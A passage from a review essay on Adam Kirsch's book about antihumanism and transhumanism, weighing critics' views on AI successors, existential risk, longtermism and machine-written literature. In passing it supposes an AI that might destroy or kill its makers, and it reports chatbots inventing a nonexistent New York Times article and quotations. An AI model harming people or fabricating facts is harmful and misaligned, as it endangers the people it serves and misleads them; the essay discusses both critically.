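Scheffler conjectures that in either case many people would lose confidence in what they were doing. A long search for a cure for cancer would seem pointless, and so might writing a history or reforming a constitution. He infers that in some ways the survival of people not yet born matters more to us than our own, since we carry on with our work even though we know we will die.

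Scheffler doesn't go as far as Kirsch's "all," since he allows that some things, such as friendship and relief from pain, might keep much of their value. Two of the philosophers who reply to him in the same volume think more would keep its value. Harry Frankfurt thinks that music and intellectual work could still be worth doing for their own sake. Susan Wolf points out that we already know humanity will end someday, and that this rarely troubles anyone. She asks why, if humanity's end in fifty years would make life absurd, its end in a billion years doesn't. Kirsch's sentence is therefore best read as a plausible guess about how people would feel, and it is more plausible for long projects like building cathedrals than for everyday pleasures like dinner with friends.

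Kirsch and Scheffler are talking about how the future matters to people alive now, so their view isn't quite longtermism either. A longtermist wants to protect future people for their own sake, and cares a great deal whether there will be a trillion of them or a million. Someone could accept everything Kirsch and Scheffler say and be content for humanity to last another thousand years. But they do offer a reason to fear extinction that doesn't depend on posthumans or on calculating how many future people there could be.

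Ćirković thinks posthuman heirs would serve as well as human ones. He says "disappear" should mean vanishing without trace, which excludes being changed into something that keeps all human values and knowledge and adds more. But describing the heirs this way assumes that they would be adequate successors. Rubin, in The New Atlantis, quotes the same sentence of Kirsch's and reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks mortality gives life meaning because each of us is a link in a chain of generations, and he counts the rise of superintelligences we couldn't understand as the same "nothingness" as extinction.

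Kirsch's view here is closer to Rubin's. He told Templeton Ideas that when humanity no longer exists "in its current form," neither will art, and everything we think of as culture will lose its value. That is surely too strong. Bostrom imagines a posthuman who, at 170, still listens to music, even if Mozart now sounds like Muzak. In The Atlantic, Kirsch raises a more worrying possibility, that our greatest achievements might mean as little to AI minds as a coyote's howl does to us.

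On Scheffler's argument, a poet or a scientist needs somebody who can take up the work and care about it, and that somebody need not have human DNA. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that he would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were conscious, were distinct individuals, and had art and curiosity beyond what their other goals demanded. He notes that even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would study physics to make better ones.

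Gradual transformation has the best chance of meeting such conditions, because each generation could teach the next. An AI that killed its makers might keep all their books but never have a reason to read them.

### Those who welcome AI successors and those who fear them

Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, argues against fearing replacement by AIs, which he counts as our descendants. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he defines "genes" as whatever parts of us code for our own behavior and that of our descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not DNA, for at least ten thousand years. We are now giving AIs our tendencies toward laughter, friendship, law and liberty, and they will tend to pass these on to the AIs they build. Hanson concludes that they are our descendants, and adds that natural selection doesn't favor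 creatures that fight their own descendants for being strange. He compares people who want to hold AI back with someone who would forbid anyone to leave Earth in case the settlers' children one day outnumbered those who stayed.

Ćirković quotes this passage against the "doomsterism" about AI, but it doesn't refute those fears. Descendants can still be dangerous. And the fact that natural selection favors something doesn't mean we should want it, since natural selection also favors having as many children as possible. Hanson argues separately that AIs won't kill us, based on steady economic growth and close monitoring of the machines. In August 2023 he thought AIs were still decades away from replacing people at most job tasks. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all predicting superintelligence within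 five years.

Others welcome succession more openly. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that Google cofounder Larry Page argued at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor" to humankind. The article also quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who thinks the few people who hold such beliefs have great influence.

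These people best fit the title of Kirsch's Atlantic essay, "The People Cheering for Humanity's End," and Yudkowsky and Soares are trying to stop them. Bostrom is also among those alarmed by the prospect. Kirsch quotes his worry that AI might leave humanity "deposed from its position as apex cogitator" within an hour or two. That worry would be odd if he welcomed the outcome.

But people who fear a hostile AI may still accept the replacement of *Homo sapiens*. Torres, a philosopher and a fierce critic of Silicon Valley, argues that the "doomers" and those who want to speed AI up both expect the future to be digital. Torres quotes Yudkowsky describing a happy future in which transformed people live in computer simulations, with Earth perhaps cleared of humans and left as a park. Torres also reports that Yudkowsky would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create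 good superintelligences. *Why I am not a successionist*, an essay by someone who considers the risk from AI low, likewise complains that a large fraction of the AI safety community would endorse replacement by a sufficiently advanced AI with the right values. That is one insider's impression of AI safety researchers, not of everyone who works on existential risk.

Kirsch suggests that existential-risk thinkers await humanity's disappearance with serenity. That is wrong if he means extinction or a massacre by machines, both of which they have spent years trying to prevent. He is much closer to the truth about gradual transformation, which Ord and Bostrom say they hope for. In Yudkowsky's version, this transformation might leave Earth as a park that people visit but no longer live in.

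## What troubles Kirsch, and how critics answer

Kirsch is uneasy even about the kind of gradual, voluntary change Ord hopes for, which might never harm anyone. He distrusts the motives behind it and fears it would damage fairness and culture.

### A religion without God

People who have lost traditional religion still want to know what they are living for. Kirsch told City Journal that the revolt against humanity gives them an answer: "the purpose of our being here is to replace ourselves." He described it to Templeton Ideas as a "post-religious religion." He thinks it stays within the limits of science but restores the sense of purpose that science took away.

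It does so through sacrifice. Monks give up riches to show their devotion to something higher, and Kirsch writes in The Atlantic that, in the same spirit, "we give our life meaning by giving it up." He ends his essay in The American Scholar with a character in Richard Powers's novel *The Overstory* who drinks poison for the sake of the trees. Kirsch says transhumanists see the replacement of humanity as a similarly worthy sacrifice.

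This description fits the antihumanists much better than the transhumanists. Rubin points out in The New Atlantis that Kurzweil promises immortality and undreamed-of sexual pleasure. People who take 250 pills a day do so for their own benefit, not as a sacrifice. Effective altruists do practice a kind of self-denial, since Giving What We Can's best-known pledge is a tenth of one's income. But they give to help people and animals, not to make way for a successor. A longtermist who neglected today's poor for the sake of the far future would mostly be sacrificing other people's interests.

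Kirsch does not quite say that the likeness to religion counts against what these people believe. He cares more about a prophecy's influence than its accuracy. His example in The Atlantic is the Gospel of Matthew, where Jesus tells his followers that some of them will live to see the Son of Man coming in his kingdom. That did not happen in any straightforward way, but the promise changed the world. The comparison therefore helps explain why an idea might spread, whether or not it is true.

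But Kirsch also uses the likeness to religion to deflate, as when he sets Kurzweil's "ultimate destiny of the universe" beside the Hindu belief that the individual soul and the world-spirit are one. The comparison gives us a reason to be extra careful with predictions that believers would love to be true, though it has no bearing on whether an engineered virus could kill everyone. Kurzweil, for example, expected medicine to reverse aging in time for him to benefit. Ord's one-in-six estimate is harder to explain as wishful thinking, although it offers believers the comfort of feeling important.

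### The most important time of all

Kirsch also criticizes apocalyptic thinkers for giving the present extraordinary significance. In The American Scholar he writes that they treat it as the "hinge of history," and he quotes Ord's remark that we stand at a crucial moment for our species. Mark O'Connell, who has written books on transhumanism and on apocalyptic anxiety, makes the same complaint in his review of Kirsch for The New York Review of Books. He finds something self-flattering in the idea of an imminent end, and he includes himself in the charge. A friend once told him that the end of the world must be a reassuring subject to write about, since he could be sure that nothing was more pressing.

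Longtermists do often talk this way. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* says their view centers on the belief that humanity is at a crossroads between self-destruction and a glorious future. But MacAskill has made one of the most careful arguments against that belief. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, a paper he first circulated in 2020, he asks when an extra unit of resources would do the most good if a person who cared about the long-term future had to spend it at once. He gives two main reasons to doubt that the answer is now.

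The first is that if a vast number of people will ever live, then before looking at any evidence we should think it very unlikely that we are among the most influential of them. Bostrom's figure of a billion years on Earth, for example, amounts to ten million centuries. If each is equally likely to be the most important, this one has a chance of one in ten million, and we would need very strong evidence to conclude that it is.

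His second reason is that people keep learning. An altruist in 1600 who wanted to protect the distant future would have known nothing about viruses or nuclear weapons and would probably have done better to save their money for later generations. We may be in the same position compared with people in 2400.

Ord has replied that we shouldn't start by assuming every century is equally likely to be decisive. Extinction can happen only once, so it is likelier to come early than late. MacAskill grants that the present is unusual in some ways. We all live on one planet, and our economy is growing at a rate that cannot last. At 2 percent a year, it would be about 10^86 times larger after ten thousand years, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. By March 2025, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse were arguing that AI might compress a century of technological progress into a decade.

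Kirsch is right that it is flattering to think we live at the hinge of history, but the case for reducing existential risk doesn't depend on it. If the risk this century is anywhere near one in six, it is worth reducing even if people in 2400 turn out to face something worse.

### Who gets to leave the body behind

Kirsch's worry about inequality came out of the lockdowns. In his 2020 essay, he observed that people who worked with words and numbers could stay home while those who stocked shelves or nursed the sick had to risk infection. He feared that technology would deepen this divide until a "virtual elite" depended on a working class that still had to live in the physical world. He compared this to the American Civil War draft, in which a man could pay a substitute to take his place. Nolen Gertz, a philosopher who reviewed the book in Commonweal, adds that only the wealthiest could afford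 to upload their minds.

The standard transhumanist reply, which Bostrom gave in the Transhumanist FAQ, is that new technologies start out expensive and get cheaper, and that governments can subsidize the ones that matter. One of Kirsch's own examples, in vitro fertilization, supports this reply. Many people found the first "test tube baby" sinister in 1978, but he writes in The American Scholar that about eight million babies have been born this way since then and that many insurers now pay for the procedure.

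However, fertility treatment doesn't help anyone get the next treatment first. Greater intelligence or a very long life might. If the rich bought these even twenty years before everyone else, they could use them to stay ahead, and preventing extinction would not stop them. An owner who lived for centuries would also pay no estate tax during that time.

Kirsch may have misidentified the elite, though. Since he wrote, AI has become good at the work his sheltered class does for a living, while a chatbot still can't stock a shelf or turn a patient over in bed. Frank Pasquale, a law professor who reviewed the book for Commonweal, remarks that a law firm can no longer ignore ChatGPT. The divide may end up being between people who own the machines and everyone else, including those who work at screens.

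### Art, and machines that write

Kirsch admitted to Templeton Ideas that he feels an instinctive revulsion at a future disconnected from the human past, because he loves the things that would disappear. In his later essays on AI, he offers more of an argument for this feeling.

In *LiteratureGPT*, a 2023 essay for the journal Liberties, Kirsch discusses chatbots' tendency to invent facts. When a reporter asked when The New York Times had first used the term "artificial intelligence," ChatGPT gave a precise date in July 1956 and Google's Bard supplied quotations from the article, but no such article exists. Kirsch writes that while a Freudian slip reveals hidden feelings, these errors reveal that there is no mind beneath the chatbot's speech. Language has turned out to be easier to imitate than the human body, though Descartes believed that a machine might imitate the body but could never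 use words as we do.

For his 2026 essay on AI writing, Kirsch asked ChatGPT for a story about the triumph of evil. It wrote about the city of Vey, built around an enormous clock whose keeper controls time. He then asked for a more literary version and one in the manner of Jane Austen. The sentences changed each time, but he could not get rid of the moral lesson. He explains that a language model is "conventions all the way down" and has no experience to go back to.

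Part of Kirsch's evidence conflicts with his own account of chatbots. He quotes ChatGPT's statement that it has no experience of style from the inside and adds, "ChatGPT told me so itself," but by his account that statement is only a likely string of words. In the earlier essay, he rightly gave no weight to Bard's statement that it could feel happiness and fear. A few prompts to one chatbot also can't show that no machine will ever write anything new.

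If Kirsch is right about machines like these, the threat to culture is that people might stop bothering to write and read. In 2023 he had described a different threat, that machines would surpass Mozart and Austen. On his newer view, any machines that outlasted us would have no conscious experience, so they could not enjoy the books we left behind. The chatbots he tested gave him no reason to expect the appreciative AI minds he had imagined in The Atlantic. He is still somewhat hopeful, and the subtitle of his 2026 essay describes machine writing as a great opportunity for literature.

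Kirsch also returned to transhumanism in September 2025, when Compact published his essay "The Tyranny of Transhumanism." The title is far less neutral than anything he said about his book in 2023, though magazine editors often write titles.

### The wisdom of repugnance

Kirsch feels all this but refuses to say that we should stop, and his disagreement with Leon Kass shows why. Kass, a molecular biologist who became a leading conservative bioethicist, argued in the 1990s that people's horror at human cloning should count against it. He wrote that in some crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason can't fully put into words, with incest as his usual example.

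Kirsch replies in The American Scholar that interracial relationships and homosexuality also once disgusted most people, and that humanity held slavery dear for millennia. He argues that reasoning helped overcome these prejudices and slavery, and that Kass would have us set it aside when we need it most. Kirsch also asks why a clone couldn't live a dignified life, given that an identical twin is a genetic duplicate too.

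Rubin thinks this misreads Kass, who never claimed that all disgust is wise. He says Kass treated repugnance as a reason to start thinking, and went on to think about cloning at length. Rubin's defense is fair, but he concedes most of Kirsch's point, because the thinking then has to justify the ban, and the disgust is no longer needed.

Gilbert Meilaender, the theologian whose Christian response appeared in Commonweal, gives feeling a larger role. Following Aristotle and C. S. Lewis, he argues that reason alone may lead us astray, so we need trained emotions to love what is good and recoil from what is evil. This is plausible about moral life in general, but it doesn't tell us which training to trust. People who recoiled from interracial marriage had often learned to from parents who thought they were raising them well.

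Kirsch finds a better argument in Kass, who defends striving. On this view, there is no glory in being Mozart if genetic engineering makes everyone Mozart. But Bostrom's imagined 170-year-old posthuman has invented new art forms, which seems to require effort, and longer lives and larger minds could bring harder problems.

### Whether Kirsch gives up too easily

Kirsch told Templeton Ideas that writing the book showed him the shortcomings of "the instinctive, humanistic argument" that we must fight these developments to preserve what we value, since disliking a technology isn't enough to stop it. He also objects on principle in the book's last chapter, writing that setting an arbitrary limit to progress is "the classic posture of the reactionary" and is incompatible with the freedom, reason and moral autonomy that humanists claim to honor.

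Rubin considers this a surrender. He asks whether the other side really stands for freedom and reason, given that a program to end humanity in time to save the climate would allow people little autonomy. He also rejects the idea that we must accept the end of the species because it will come someday, since every individual dies and nobody thinks that justifies murder. Kirsch closes by hoping that we won't have "the bad luck to be born into the last generation." Rubin finds this irresponsible in the sense used by the philosopher Hans Jonas, who taught that we have a duty to keep humanity in existence.

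Rubin is right that a limit with good reasons behind it isn't arbitrary, and that a humanist can defend one without becoming a reactionary. But he goes too far when he says that Kirsch has in effect joined the advocates of extinction, since Kirsch hopes to miss the disaster and doesn't recommend it. Kirsch declines to give a verdict, which leaves room for Rubin's reading and for others. Randall and Pasquale both took the book as a call to arms. In *Trans Antihumanism*, a 2023 review, Randall complains that Kirsch takes the premises of both movements too seriously but credits him with alerting humanists to a danger. Pasquale thinks Kirsch wants a renewed defense of the human.

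Ord defends more or less the same duty as Jonas. Jonas is a conservative critic of transhumanism and Ord is one of Kirsch's leading transhumanists, but both think letting humanity die out would be a grave wrong, though they disagree about what humanity may turn into.

Meilaender thinks the problem is humanism itself. He finds it too proud to call the individual human being the source of all value. Christians honor human life because God has honored it by taking a human body. This also gives them a reason to value birth, which antihumanists want to stop and transhumanists would make unnecessary. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Larry Temkin. A grandmother of 60, a mother of 35 and a daughter of 9 are at very different points in life. If all three lived another ten thousand years, they would be 10,060, 10,035 and 10,009, and the differences would hardly matter.

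Readers without religious faith can also see what would be lost there, though some might accept that loss in exchange for ten thousand years with their grandmother. The theological part of the case will persuade fewer people. It also doesn't imply that *Homo sapiens* is permanent, since Meilaender notes that Christians expect earthly human life to end. John Haught, the other theologian in the Commonweal symposium, calls human beings stewards of consciousness, which is surprisingly close to the "sole stewardship of reason" that Kirsch says makes transhumanists care about existential risk.

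### Which humans, and which machines

Other critics think Kirsch excuses people who deserve blame. Gertz objects to blaming "humanity" for climate change when particular corporations and governments have done most to cause it, because if everyone is guilty, nobody in particular has to stop. He prefers the term "Capitalocene" to "Anthropocene." He calls the two schools a "revolt against responsibility," because the first makes reform look hopeless and the second presents the heads of technology companies as saviors. He also says Kirsch makes both seem more convincing than they are by leaving out obvious objections, such as that nobody has explained how a physical thing can be conscious.

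O'Connell also thinks Kirsch pays no serious attention to capitalism. He argues in The New York Review of Books that workers become obsolete because of how owners use technology, not because of technology itself. He also thinks Kirsch applies the term "antihumanist" too broadly. Some of the philosophers Kirsch includes only want to blur the line between people and things, which O'Connell considers no more hostile to human existence than Buddhism is.

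Kirsch's best point is his worry that AI could make people "obsolete." He calculates that an AI as intelligent as Einstein, running a million times faster than a brain, could do 2,739 years of Einstein's thinking in a day, and he wonders what reason we would then have to exist. O'Connell answers that a person isn't a device for producing thoughts, and that only someone with "a very impoverished conception of human life" could suppose that a faster thinker makes the rest of us redundant.

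This refutes the claim that humanity ought to disappear, but doesn't address the danger that a powerful AI might destroy us anyway. Pasquale would answer both by arguing that AI is less capable than its reputation suggests. He traces much of the talk of sentient chatbots and existential risk to companies that want the public to be awed and regulators to be timid. In 2023 he could point to crashing self-driving cars and a Go program that people had learned to beat, but arguments based on what machines do badly soon go out of date, and AI has improved enormously since then. His demand that companies answer in court for what their products do doesn't depend on the products being weak. Company self-interest also doesn't easily explain *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Arc describes as the culmination of Yudkowsky's life's work, since he and Soares want to halt what the companies are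 doing.

### Unlikely allies

Kirsch predicts in The Atlantic that antihumanists and transhumanists "may often find themselves on the same side" in coming political struggles. He told City Journal that the birth rate might divide them from everyone else, with religious conservatives wanting more children and secular, highly educated people wanting fewer.

MacAskill wants almost the opposite of the world of 70 million people that Kirsch thinks both camps could welcome. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a hostile review of *What We Owe the Future*, quotes his principle that "more of a good thing is better." He applies this to people, arguing that a larger civilization is better if future lives are good enough. He also fears that falling birth rates would mean fewer researchers, and that technical progress might stall when we can build terrible weapons but not yet protect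 ourselves from them. He doesn't want governments to force anyone to have children, but he thinks having them can be a way of doing good. Elon Musk, whom O'Connell treats as a typical transhumanist, has warned for years that population collapse threatens civilization.

Kirsch has some support for his broader view that it is no longer unthinkable to question whether humanity should survive. When a New York Times interviewer asked Peter Thiel in 2025 whether he wanted the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated at length. Comment's *Awake O Sleeper* treats the hesitation as a cultural warning sign and cites Kirsch's book. But Thiel opposes the people who campaign against existential risk. In lectures that autumn, according to press reports, he named Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as the sort of people who want to stop science.

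The campaigners found new allies in 2025, including religious conservatives, who had been expected to oppose them. That October, the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included leading AI researchers, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Steve Bannon and a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

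Paul Kingsnorth, one of Kirsch's antihumanists, has moved in the same direction. He joined the Orthodox Church in 2021, and in September 2025, the same month as Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he published *Against the Machine*, a long attack on modern technology. He wants to prevent the "unmaking of humanity" named in its subtitle.
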